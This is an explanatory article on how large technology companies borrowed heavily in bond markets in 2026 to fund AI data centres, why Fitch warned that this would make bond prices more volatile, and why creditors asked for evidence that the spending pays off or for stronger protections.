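# Creditors, Fitch Ratings and Big Tech's borrowing for AI in November 2026

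## How large technology companies came to borrow for AI

In 2026 the largest American technology companies became some of the biggest borrowers in the corporate bond market, mainly to build data centres for artificial intelligence. In November Fitch Ratings, one of the three big credit rating agencies, warned that this debt would make bond markets more volatile, and the business news channel CNBC reported that creditors were examining it more closely. That month the bank JPMorgan also forecast that companies would raise $450 billion for AI by selling highly rated bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026).

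Investors call these companies hyperscalers because they run cloud computing at the largest scale. The name usually covers Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and some counts in 2026 add SpaceX. Until 2024 they hardly needed lenders. Their businesses brought in enough cash to pay for new buildings and equipment, with plenty left for shareholders (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*). The usual five sold $20 billion of bonds in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months of the year. Gerut (2026), in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing*, puts the 2025 figure at $121 billion. In 2026 the five had sold about $152 billion by the middle of May, more than in all of 2025.

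### Capital spending outgrew cash

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' combined capex in 2025 at about $410 billion. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts Microsoft's 2026 capex at about $170 billion. The total for the four is $720 billion to $740 billion, at least three-quarters more than in 2025. The rating agency S&P expects capex by these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX to reach a combined $1.3 trillion in 2027.

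Cash from operations also grew, but much more slowly. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex. When it turns negative, a company has to cover the shortfall by drawing on its savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex, which Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* was 121% of its operating cash flow. Operations brought in about $42.3 billion, so free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet still reported a profit of $26.2 billion that quarter. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, so each quarter's profit reflects only part of that cost, while the cash leaves when the company pays its builders and chipmakers.

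Amazon has the largest shortfall. Its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to 30 September, and its capital spending had grown faster than expected, according to 徐 (2026), in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行*. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, at minus $2.12 billion, according to 정 (2026), in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*. Oracle's had turned negative earlier. In its financial year to May, its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, even though it took in $32 billion from operations.

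This happened faster than analysts expected. In the forecasts that Eufinger and Sakasai used in June, Alphabet and Meta would each have slightly more cash than capex in 2026, and Microsoft was the only one of the five companies with a much larger surplus. But Alphabet's free cash flow was negative by $5.9 billion in the second quarter and by more in the third, when analysts had expected it to roughly break even.

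In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of stock, more than four times that quarter's shortfall. It probably raised the extra money for the fourth quarter. Rijo calculates that Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its own plan. If operations bring in about as much as they did in the third quarter, Alphabet will need another $20 billion to $30 billion to cover that spending.

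Shareholders are also paying for part of the build-out. Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion in June, and Meta announced plans in October to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, its largest such plan, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

### Who sold what in 2026

Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, tallied the year's bonds in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), published on 30 November. By his count, Amazon had sold $63 billion of bonds in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies, Alphabet $45 billion and about $35 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, while Microsoft had sold none.

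Despite its date, the tally leaves out the deals that Alphabet and Meta made after they reported results at the end of October. Its Alphabet figures match the company's filing for the nine months to 30 September, which showed $45 billion in dollar notes and $35.8 billion in foreign-currency notes, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Its $25 billion for Meta comes from a single sale in April. Meta roughly doubled that total in two days in November. It sold $15 billion of bonds on 3 November, as *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) records, and the next day it sold €9 billion in its first euro issue, worth about $10.1 billion according to 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026).

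Alphabet launched a €6 billion sale on 2 November and priced C$6 billion (US$4.19 billion) on 19 November. In between it sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, which drew about US$5 billion of early orders, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). SpaceX, which Brill does not list, sold $25 billion in June. With those deals added, and euros converted at the rate implied by Meta's sale, the year to the end of November looks like this:

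| Company | Dollar bonds | Other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63bn | about $36bn | about $99bn |
| Alphabet | $45bn | about $47bn, plus the Hong Kong and Singapore bonds | at least $92bn |
| Meta | $40bn | about $10bn | about $50bn |
| Oracle | $25bn | none in Brill's tally | $25bn |
| SpaceX | $25bn | none reported | $25bn |
| Microsoft | none | none | none |

The sum is a little over $290 billion, well over twice what the usual five sold in 2025 on either count. This is a minimum, because Brill gives no cut-off date for Amazon or Oracle. It also excludes money raised by special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that own a data centre and borrow against it. Their debt often stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

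Microsoft has not issued a bond since 2017, which fits its stronger cash position. JPMorgan's analysts still called the company the biggest unknown in their August forecast, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026).

Roughly half of Alphabet's borrowing was in foreign currencies. Tuoi Tre News' *Alphabet raises $3.9 billion in inaugural Australian dollar bond* (2026) reports that this included its first Australian dollar sale, of A$5.5 billion, in August. Selling abroad reaches investors who buy little or no dollar debt, and it reduces some of the pressure on the American market. Headline yields can also look much lower. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) reports yields of 2.5% to 5.2% on those bonds, but a company that needs dollars must also include the cost of exchanging the money and protecting against currency moves.

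"AI debt" is the market's term. In its Canadian filing, Alphabet says only that the money is for general corporate purposes, which could include repaying older debt. The notes are senior and unsecured, so buyers have a claim on Alphabet as a whole, including its search advertising business, but not on any particular data centre.

### How a bond is sold and priced

A bond is a loan made by many investors, who can later sell their holdings to one another. The borrower promises to pay a fixed amount each year, called the coupon, and to repay the principal on a set date. The yield is the annual return to someone who buys the bond at today's price and holds it until that date. Because the payments are fixed, the yield rises when the price falls.

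The yield on a company's bond has two parts. The first is the yield on a government bond of the same maturity, which the company does not control. This was high in the autumn of 2026. The Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate in September for the first time in three years (Zengin Okay 2026, in *Fitch*), and ten-year Treasury yields had reached their highest level since 2007. The second part is the credit spread, the extra yield investors want for lending to the company instead of the government. Investors quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

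Meta's dollar sale on 3 November shows how banks set the final spread. The sale had five parts with different maturities. The banks running it first suggested a spread of about 250 basis points for the longest part, due in 2056. Investors then placed orders, which are listed in the order book. The book for the whole $15 billion sale peaked at $58 billion, 3.9 times the amount on offer, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). This demand let the banks cut the spread to 220 basis points, still nearly 90 more than Meta had paid in April. The banks then divide the bonds among the buyers and take a fee, which was about C$30 million, or half a percent of the total, on Alphabet's Canadian sale.

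The size of an order book is a poor measure of investors' confidence, though news reports tend to treat it as one. Investors who expect to get only a fraction of what they ask for often ask for more than they want, and they can withdraw when the banks cut the spread. The early orders for Alphabet's Hong Kong and Singapore bonds included some from the banks arranging the deals. Above all, the size of the book depends on the spread the borrower offers. Alphabet's euro sale on 2 November drew a little over €17 billion of orders for €6 billion of bonds, according to *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026). Two days later Meta, the weaker credit, offered a higher spread than Alphabet and drew €53 billion of orders for €9 billion of bonds, the largest book ever for a European corporate bond.

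Strong demand for a new bond does not protect it afterwards. Oracle's dollar bond sale in February attracted a record $129 billion of orders. By 21 July, the price of a credit default swap on Oracle, a contract that pays out if the company defaults, had hit an all-time high, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*.

The new-issue concession, the extra yield on a new bond over what the borrower's existing bonds already pay, is a better gauge of how willingly investors are lending. In February Oracle paid no concession, and its new bonds yielded 5 to 15 basis points less than its existing debt implied. Alphabet and Meta, which have far better ratings, had to pay 10 to 15 basis points extra on deals that the fund manager Janus Henderson analysed, Gerut reports. On a $25 billion sale that comes to between $25 million and $37.5 million a year, a small sum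 for either company. The concession may matter more to investors who already own the older bonds, because those bonds have to fall in price until their yield matches that of the new ones.

How far a bond's price falls depends on its duration, which is roughly the percentage drop in price when the bond's yield rises by one percentage point. A 30-year bond that pays 6% has a duration of about 14. If its spread widens by 20 basis points, or 0.2 of a percentage point, and government yields don't change, its price falls by about 14 × 0.2 = 2.8%. An investor holding $100 million of the bond then has a paper loss of $2.8 million, even if the borrower is nowhere near default. Meta's 30-year bond of October 2025 paid a spread of 98 basis points, so a 2.8% loss would cancel nearly three years of the extra income its buyers were getting for taking the risk.

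JPMorgan found that spreads on some hyperscaler bonds widened by about 15 basis points after the market took in roughly $75 billion of extra supply in June and July 2026. SpaceX's bonds did much worse. Its 30-year bond fell from 99.5 to 89.7 cents on the dollar in the four weeks after its sale in June, a loss of almost 10%, while its five-year bond lost about 2%. Long-dated Treasuries were also falling at the time, so a wider spread on SpaceX's debt explains only part of the drop. The 30-year bond lost more than the five-year mostly because the price of a longer-duration bond is more sensitive to changes in yield.

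### The rating scale

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch ratings run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with a plus or minus for finer steps. The Moody's equivalents are Aaa, Aa, A and Baa, with the numbers 1 to 3 for finer steps. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB-, or Baa3 at Moody's, and everything below it is called high yield, or junk. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so a company that falls below that grade loses many of its buyers at once. Agencies also publish an outlook, which signals where a rating may go next.

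| Company | Moody's | S&P | Fitch | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Aa2, stable | AA+, stable | none listed | 20 November |
| Amazon | A1 | AA | AA- | 21 July |
| Meta | Aa3 | AA-, negative | none listed | early November |
| SpaceX | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB | 21 July |
| Oracle | Baa2 | BBB- | BBB | 21 July |

The July ratings come from GlobalCapital's list, and an agency may have changed one since. Microsoft, which GlobalCapital left out, has long held the top rating from Moody's and S&P. S&P cut Oracle in July to the lowest rating above junk.

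The companies pay for their own ratings. Critics have objected for decades that an agency which grades harshly may lose the customer. The agencies reply that a rating is worthless to the borrower once investors stop believing it. S&P, at least, was willing to displease Meta by lowering the outlook on its rating to negative on 30 October, four days before the dollar bond sale. S&P expected capex to stay high and free cash flow to stay below zero. Moody's rated the new bonds Aa3 and said it expected Meta to go on holding more cash than debt.

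Ratings also change slowly, and in 2026 bond prices moved before they did. SpaceX paid a spread of at most 175 basis points on the bonds it sold in June. In November, Meta paid 220 basis points on its longest bond, although Moody's and S&P both rated it four notches higher than SpaceX.

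## Fitch's case that AI borrowing will make bond markets more volatile

In November 2026 Fitch warned that AI borrowing would make bond markets more volatile, meaning that prices would move more in either direction. This risk is separate from whether Alphabet or Meta will repay their lenders. Earlier in the year, Fitch had mostly been worried about a fall in AI investment.

### Fitch's earlier warnings

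Fitch's Global Risk Outlook for the third quarter, published in late July, named two short-term dangers to credit worldwide, a market correction in AI and the conflict between the US and Iran, according to The Standard's *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk*. In such a correction, investors would lower their estimates of what AI will eventually earn, and share prices and spending would fall. Carrier Management (2026) called Fitch's warning the bluntest so far from any major rating agency.

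Fitch argued that shares, bonds and economic growth had all come to depend on AI. American share prices, measured against ten years of company earnings, were close to the levels of the late-1990s dotcom boom. US companies had sold 26% more bonds in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX together had sold about $182 billion of investment-grade bonds, according to The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*. IT investment alone had added 1.4 percentage points to US economic growth in the first quarter. Fitch thought markets could absorb a modest pullback but that a larger, longer one might spread to the wider economy. It did not forecast a correction or call one imminent.

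In another report that month, Fitch similarly described the US credit outlook as increasingly dependent on confidence in AI investment, according to webindia123's *US credit outlook tied to AI investment confidence* (2026).

On 28 October Fitch said that all its main global risks had worsened during the third quarter, as Zengin Okay reported. These included AI, high energy prices and tighter funding. According to 第一财经's *惠誉警告称，人工智能热潮和收益率上升威胁全球市场* (2026), Fitch also said that a correction might start if spending on AI infrastructure outran the demand that customers can sustain and then dropped sharply. That would hurt the companies that supply the data centres as well as the wider capital markets.

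Fitch published a calmer report on the US a day later, which expected credit conditions to stay "broadly benign". It raised its forecast for US economic growth in 2027 to 2.1%, partly because of AI investment. It also warned that competition and cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could weaken AI companies' pricing power and lead them to rethink their capital spending plans within one to three years. In Fitch's adverse scenario, where AI shares fall heavily, the US economy shrinks by 0.6% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *US credit outlook remains broadly benign despite higher rates, AI funding risks* (2026). That is 2.7 percentage points below Fitch's main forecast. But the scenario begins with falling share prices, so it is weak evidence about the effect of borrowing alone.

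Fitch's November warning is about the borrowing itself, because selling a lot of bonds can move prices even if AI spending goes to plan. That month, Fitch still kept a "Neutral" outlook on governments for 2027 and expected broadly stable credit conditions, even though public debt and borrowing costs were rising, as webindia123's *Fitch sets 'Neutral' global sovereign outlook for 2027* (2026) reports.

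### How heavy borrowing can make prices swing

More borrowing makes bond prices more volatile only if investors keep changing their minds about how much debt is coming or how risky it is. If they know that a company will sell $25 billion of bonds every quarter, they can mark down its debt in advance, and the price then stays at that lower level.

AI borrowers give them plenty of reasons to do so. The US Treasury sells far more debt than any company, but it publishes its auction schedule months ahead. A large company with its paperwork in place can announce a bond sale in the morning and finish it the same day. In October, credit strategists complained that AI companies were signalling their sales poorly and that the supply would continue for years (Baird-Remba, 2026, *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*).

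The supply is also uneven. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) reports that borrowers worldwide had raised a record $599 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by 29 November, including $115 billion in June and $80 billion in November. They raised an average of about $45 billion in each of the other nine months. Some of this bunching is predictable, because companies usually avoid selling bonds just before they report results and return to the market soon afterwards, but the size of each sale is much harder to guess.

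Even rumours of new borrowing can move credit markets. In early October, after reports that SpaceX and the chip designer Broadcom might raise more than $100 billion between them, the price of default protection on several AI borrowers rose to high levels before either company had sold any of the new debt, according to 金融界's *近5000亿美元新债压顶，科技巨头AI基建融资引发违约担忧* (2026). Broadcom alone might raise about $600 billion over the next few years, so many more surprises are possible.

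#### New bonds reprice old ones

When a company sells new bonds, the new-issue concession also affects the prices of bonds that investors already own. LPL Financial's *AI's New Frontier* puts the average concession on hyperscaler bonds at around 12 basis points, against about 2.5 for the wider market. Suppose a company has $50 billion of bonds outstanding, with an average duration of 10, and sells another $25 billion at a 12-basis-point concession. If the old bonds' yields rise by the full 12 basis points, their price falls by about 10 × 0.12% = 1.2%, a paper loss of $600 million for investors. The concession costs the company only $30 million a year in extra interest.

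The company therefore has little incentive to limit its bond sales, and its existing bondholders have good reason to worry about the next one. They may sell early or demand a larger concession next time. Prices often recover once long-term investors have bought the new bonds, but the next sale can push them down again.

Demand can also vary a lot from one sale to the next. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated that investors ordered nearly five dollars of hyperscaler bonds for each dollar on sale in February, but less than two in July. Fortune (2026) reports that the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point. Slok concluded that investors might need wider spreads to buy more hyperscaler debt. Meta's dollar sale in November fits his conclusion, since it drew plenty of orders but at a much wider spread than in April.

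#### Long maturities magnify each move

Companies sell long-dated bonds to pay for data centres partly because they expect to use the buildings for decades. LPL Financial cites Wall Street estimates of $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026, with as much duration as $360 billion of ten-year bonds. A change in yields therefore moves the price of the AI bonds, on average, about 1.2 times as much as the price of ten-year bonds.

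At a 6% yield, a 30-year bond has a duration of about 14, nearly twice the ten-year bond's duration of a little over 7. Extending the maturity beyond 30 years adds much less. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February, the first from a technology company in decades, according to IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE. At the same yield, a 100-year bond has a duration of only about 17, because payments due in the 2090s are worth very little today.

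Some buyers of long bonds, such as life insurers and pension funds, need payments far in the future and often hold bonds until they mature, so they have less reason to sell when prices dip. But the fund manager PIMCO says that very large offerings have started to test how much long-dated AI debt investors want.

#### A few connected companies fill the indices

Most bond indices weight companies by their outstanding debt, so when a company borrows more, funds that track an index have to put a larger share of their money into its bonds. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* reports that AI borrowing is raising these funds' exposure to technology, and GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* argues that investors can hardly avoid buying the bonds in some form.

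The effect would be larger among AA-rated company bonds than across the whole investment-grade market. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon make up about a third of the US index of AA-rated company bonds and a fifth of its euro equivalent, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行热潮颠覆信用市场避险规则* (2026). If the three companies' spreads all widened by 30 basis points and nothing else moved, the average spread on the US index would rise by about 10 basis points. AI-related debt makes up about 15% of the whole investment-grade market, by IESE's estimate, so the same widening across all of that debt would raise the market's average spread by only 4.5 basis points.

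The companies also depend on one another, which makes it harder for investors to spread their risk. Ten equally volatile bonds that move independently make a portfolio about a third as volatile as each bond. If they all move together, the portfolio is as volatile as a single bond. AI borrowers are nearer the second case because they sell each other chips and computing power, invest in the same AI developers and guarantee some of their suppliers' debts. Tobias Adrian, a special adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that a loss of earnings at one company could therefore spread quickly to the others, 徐 reports.

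In a typical sell-off, investors can move into higher-rated bonds for safety, but this works less well when the supply of those bonds is growing fastest. 中财网 reports that by the end of November the average spread on AA bonds was close to, or even above, that on some A-rated bonds. Analysts thought the usual gap might take more than eighteen months to return, and would do so only if the big companies sold fewer bonds and showed that their spending was paying off. Among junk bonds, the weakest borrowers still paid far more than the stronger ones.

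City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* adds a longer-term argument. Banks and telecoms companies used to dominate the bond market, and their steady cash flows protected it from swings in technology shares. Apollo expects hyperscalers to make up about half of the ten largest borrowers by the end of the decade. However, bank bonds were at the centre of the 2008 credit crisis, the worst in living memory, which weakens the argument. Replacing some of those bonds with Alphabet's debt could make the market safer in a banking crisis but more fragile in a technology slump.

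#### Hedging and forced selling

Banks that lend to AI projects often buy credit default swaps to protect themselves. This can push up their price even if nobody has become more pessimistic about the borrower. Other investors may read the higher price as a sign of trouble and sell their bonds. Adrian also pointed to investors who have bet on AI with borrowed money, through leveraged funds and derivatives. When prices fall, they may have to sell, which pushes prices down further.

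The trading firm Citadel Securities saw early signs in late October that the strain was reaching the wider credit market. It worried about a growing gap between what technology executives think they can raise and what asset managers are willing to buy, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). But it did not predict a credit crunch, and technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars that week.

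Li Chang, a director at S&P, had seen less spillover. 徐 reports that hyperscalers' spreads widened between September 2025 and July 2026 as the companies borrowed more, while spreads across the technology sector and investment-grade borrowers generally stayed low. The two accounts cover different periods, so the strain may have begun to spread after July. Until then, there was good evidence that the supply of bonds moved prices for the hyperscalers, but little evidence that it did so for the market as a whole.

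### Why volatility is not default

Volatility hurts some bondholders badly even when no borrower is in trouble. A fund that bought the 30-year bond Meta sold in November can lose 10% on paper in a bad month and still receive every payment on time until 2056. The loss becomes real if the fund has to sell, for example because its investors want their money back. An insurer that can wait may hardly care.

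The hyperscalers doing most of the borrowing were far from default. LPL Financial found that their leverage after a new bond sale was often only 0.4 to 0.7, against almost 3 for the average investment-grade company. Oracle's finances are much weaker, and even low leverage would not protect a bond buyer from a fall in price.

Forecasters expect more defaults in 2027, but mainly among companies other than those building AI data centres. JPMorgan expects the default rate on leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) to rise from 1.96% in October 2026 to 4.5% in 2027, and the rate on high-yield bonds to rise only from 2.63% to 2.75%, according to 金融界's *AI泡沫破裂的首张多米诺骨牌？* (2026). Most leveraged loans have floating interest rates, so higher policy rates quickly raise the borrowers' costs. Many of the borrowers are software companies, whose businesses AI threatens. If AI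 works well, they could default even while the companies building the data centres keep paying their debts.

Fitch similarly distinguished between strong and weak borrowers in October. It found investment-grade spreads near their lowest in years, while yields on CCC-rated debt, far down the junk scale, had risen by about 480 basis points since the start of 2026. By its count, the default rate on private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) reached a record 6.3% in the year to September. A "broadly benign" outlook is compatible with all of this, and with large swings in the price of debt from borrowers that never miss a payment.

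The low spreads suggest that investors were not expecting many highly rated companies to default, but they also leave little cushion if investors change their minds. On 4 December, S&P similarly noted that spreads were unusually narrow and that weaker borrowers could lose access to the market sooner, although it expected credit to remain available in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

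Volatility can lead to default when a company has to borrow while the market is unsettled. Alphabet can wait a few weeks for the market to calm down, but a smaller company that has to repay an old loan this month may not be able to. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and has a much lower credit rating than Alphabet, had bonds yielding nearly 15% in mid-November. If yields stay that high, companies like it may be unable to refinance their debts at a rate they can afford.

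### What would bear the warning out in 2027

Day-to-day movement in credit spreads is the main thing to watch. If the spread on a bond climbs steadily from 100 to 150 basis points over the year, the company's borrowing has become more expensive, but the bond has not been very volatile. If the spread starts at 100, jumps to 150, falls to 90 and ends the year back at 100, the bond has been volatile despite no net change. News reports that give only the spread at the start and end of the year would not show these swings.

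Spreads are a better test of Fitch's warning than yields, because yields also move with inflation, oil prices and the Federal Reserve's decisions. Comparing AI borrowers' bonds with other companies' bonds of similar rating and maturity would also help. The evidence would strongly support Fitch if daily changes in investment-grade spreads were larger than in 2026, were largest around big AI bond sales or rumours of them, and extended to companies that have nothing to do with AI. If only AI borrowers' bonds became more volatile, the warning would be right about those bonds but too broad.

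The clearest evidence against Fitch's case would be a year in which companies sold about $450 billion of high-grade AI bonds, as JPMorgan forecasts, and spreads moved no more than before. This could happen if investors got used to the supply, or if companies helped them absorb it by announcing plans earlier and selling shorter-term bonds. The mechanisms could still be real in that case, but borrowers and investors would have contained them.

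A sudden cut in AI spending would be harder to interpret, because bond prices would probably swing widely while companies borrowed less. That would fit Fitch's July and October warnings about a correction better than the claim that heavy borrowing itself makes markets volatile. A rise in software companies' defaults would not settle the matter either, since Fitch could be right about volatility with or without it.

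## Creditors' case that companies must show the spending pays

Fitch's warning about volatility would apply even if every new data centre made money. In the autumn of 2026, other creditors made the more basic complaint that they could not tell whether the data centres would make money. They wanted better evidence or better protection before lending more.

CNBC and Reuters reported in November that creditors were looking harder at AI debt, but the doubts had started earlier. In July Bank of America wrote that investors were "pushing back" after a bond sale drew orders for 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March, Fortune reports. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that by mid-October financiers were starting to say openly that the spending did not look able to pay off. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as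 AI debt selloff starts* (2026) attributes the fall in AI companies' bonds since October to worry that returns would come too slowly to justify the debt.

### Who was holding back

A sell-off on 5 November cut $2.5 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. By 9 November, some banks that had been keen to fund AI projects were telling others in the market that they would be reluctant to fund more, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Some hesitated even when Anthropic or Google backed the deal. The Democrats had also just won Congress in the midterm elections, which raised the prospect of tighter oversight of data centres.

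Much of this account comes from unnamed bankers speaking a few days after a market fall, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change. The people who spoke on the record had different concerns:

| Who | Firm | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Poggi, finance partner | Ropes & Gray, a law firm | Lenders' books are full, and they are deciding whether they have lent enough for the year |
| Tan Teck Long, chief executive | OCBC, a Singapore bank | The bank structures its deals to make sure that the cash flow is there |
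| Jay Bala, chief executive | AIP, an asset manager | Most banks and credit investors will wait and see |
| Matt Brill, head of North American investment-grade credit | Invesco | Investors are still willing to lend but want more protection |

A fund manager at Wellington Management argued that heavy capital spending will eventually hurt the companies' cash flow and leverage if nobody knows how AI investment will turn into revenue, 徐 reports. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, was more worried about interest rates. He thought AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if rates stayed this high for more than a quarter or two.

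Better evidence of profits would not resolve Poggi's concern, because a bank that limits its lending to one industry will stop at that limit however good the next project looks. At JPMorgan, the category of property loans that includes data centres had grown to $29 billion by the end of September, or 12% of the bank's commercial property lending, up from 8% three years earlier. The data-centre share is smaller, since the category also includes other kinds of building. Reuters found lenders elsewhere asking how much more exposure they wanted.

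The large companies could still borrow, and Alphabet sold its Canadian bonds two weeks after the sell-off. Banks and investors pulled back most from standalone data-centre operators and from neoclouds, the companies that rent out AI chips. In September, one neocloud, Nebius, considered selling high-yield bonds. In October it dropped the idea and arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured on its assets.

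### Why lenders and shareholders judge a bet differently

Shareholders own whatever is left after a company pays its debts, which has no upper limit, while lenders get back at most their principal and the agreed interest. Once the company can comfortably pay lenders both, a larger bet can only make them worse off.

Suppose a company must repay its lenders $105 million in one year ($100 million of principal plus 5% interest). It can choose a small project or a large one, and each has an even chance of going well or badly.

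| Project and outcome | Value of the company | Lenders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, goes well | $120m | $105m | $15m |
| Small, goes badly | $110m | $105m | $5m |
| Large, goes well | $200m | $105m | $95m |
| Large, goes badly | $60m | $60m | nothing |

The large project is the better investment overall because it makes the company worth $130 million on average, against $115 million with the small one. But all the gain goes to the shareholders, whose average payoff rises from $10 million to $47.5 million, while the lenders' falls from $105 million to $82.5 million.

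Lenders who know about the large project in advance can charge more interest. To get $105 million on average, they would need to be promised $150 million, or 50% interest. The shareholders would still prefer the large project because they would get $25 million on average. But lenders who have already agreed to 5% cannot ask for more. An investor who bought a hyperscaler's 30-year bond in 2025 is in that position each time the company raises its spending plans.

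The example overstates the risk of lending to a company like Alphabet. If the company in the table also owned a search business worth $1 billion, it would repay its lenders in full even if the large project failed completely. Its bondholders would mainly worry about a lower credit rating and a lower price for their bonds. The table is much more accurate for a neocloud with no other business.

Spending too little can also hurt lenders. If AI replaces web search, having invested nothing in it might make Alphabet a riskier borrower in 2056 than having invested too much. In July, though, investors seemed more worried about overspending. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* reported that default protection on Apple's debt was the cheapest among the large technology companies, and Apple had not committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI. But Apple already had very strong finances,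 and these contracts usually last only five years.

Creditors also have their own reason to want AI spending to create value for shareholders. Selling shares, as Alphabet has done and Meta plans to do, protects bondholders because the company never has to repay the money it raises. If shareholders come to think AI spending destroys value, selling shares becomes more expensive, and the company has to borrow more or build less.

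### What lenders now ask for

Credit investors increasingly want faster repayment, finished projects, stronger leases and more collateral, according to Brill. All of these make lenders less dependent on AI paying off.

AI chips lose value quickly, so a lender that takes them as security runs a risk if it waits until the final date to be repaid the whole principal, as ordinary bondholders do. Suppose a lender advances $100 million against chips that are worth $100 million and lose $20 million a year. After three years the chips are worth $40 million. If the borrower has paid only interest, it still owes $100 million, and if it defaults, the lender can recover only $40 million by selling the chips. If the borrower has repaid $20 million of principal a year, it owes $40 million, which the chips still cover.

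A half-built data centre earns no rent and needs more money to finish. 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026) reports that Moody's expects demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027, but also expects chip shortages and limited power supplies to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. If construction stalls, the lender may have to choose between putting in more money and taking over an unfinished building. An investor who waits until a project is complete avoids that choice, but someone else still has to finance the construction. Moody's thinks that most of the technology giants can carry more debt, and that more of the risk will move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centres.

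The tenant's rent repays the loan, so the terms of the lease matter to lenders. Reuters reports that they have been checking what service the operator must provide, when the site has to open, and when a large technology customer can reduce or end its commitment. A 15-year loan is much riskier if the tenant can leave after five years, because repayment then depends on what someone will pay for an ageing data centre. Lenders are also testing whether a project's cash flow would survive a recession.

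Collateral protects the lender who gets it but can leave other lenders worse off. 徐 reports that in the autumn Amazon announced a financing arrangement of up to $80 billion, secured on the hardware it will buy. If Amazon defaulted, those lenders would have first claim on the chips, and holders of its ordinary bonds would have to rely on what was left. This matters very little while Amazon is so far from default, but it would be a serious concern if a weaker company borrowed this way.

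Most hyperscaler bonds offer none of these protections and place few limits on what the company does with the money. An investor who dislikes the risk can only demand a wider spread or refuse to buy. Brill says Invesco is keeping some money back because it expects the bonds to get cheaper. Investors in that position gain from wider spreads on new bonds, so their public doubts about AI spending are partly bargaining. The doubts may still be right, but this is a reason to look for evidence from people who are not about to buy.

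### S&P has to assume the returns

Rating agencies should be better placed to judge, because companies often show them unpublished information. But S&P has no figure for the return on AI investment either. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) quotes S&P as writing that "the big six hyperscalers don't quantify their returns on investment on AI". S&P suggested that the return might be hard to calculate, or that the companies might prefer not to share it.

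The return on AI spending is probably hard to work out. When Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, the benefit is mixed in with the rest of its advertising revenue. Google can use the same chips for its own search engine and for cloud customers. The companies also pay for a data centre years before they know how much it will earn. Even so, they could publish partial figures that lenders would find useful, such as revenue from customers who rent AI chips.

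S&P Global Ratings therefore assumes that the investment will pay off. Its models generally project faster revenue growth and slower capex growth in 2028, according to *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). S&P expects all six companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

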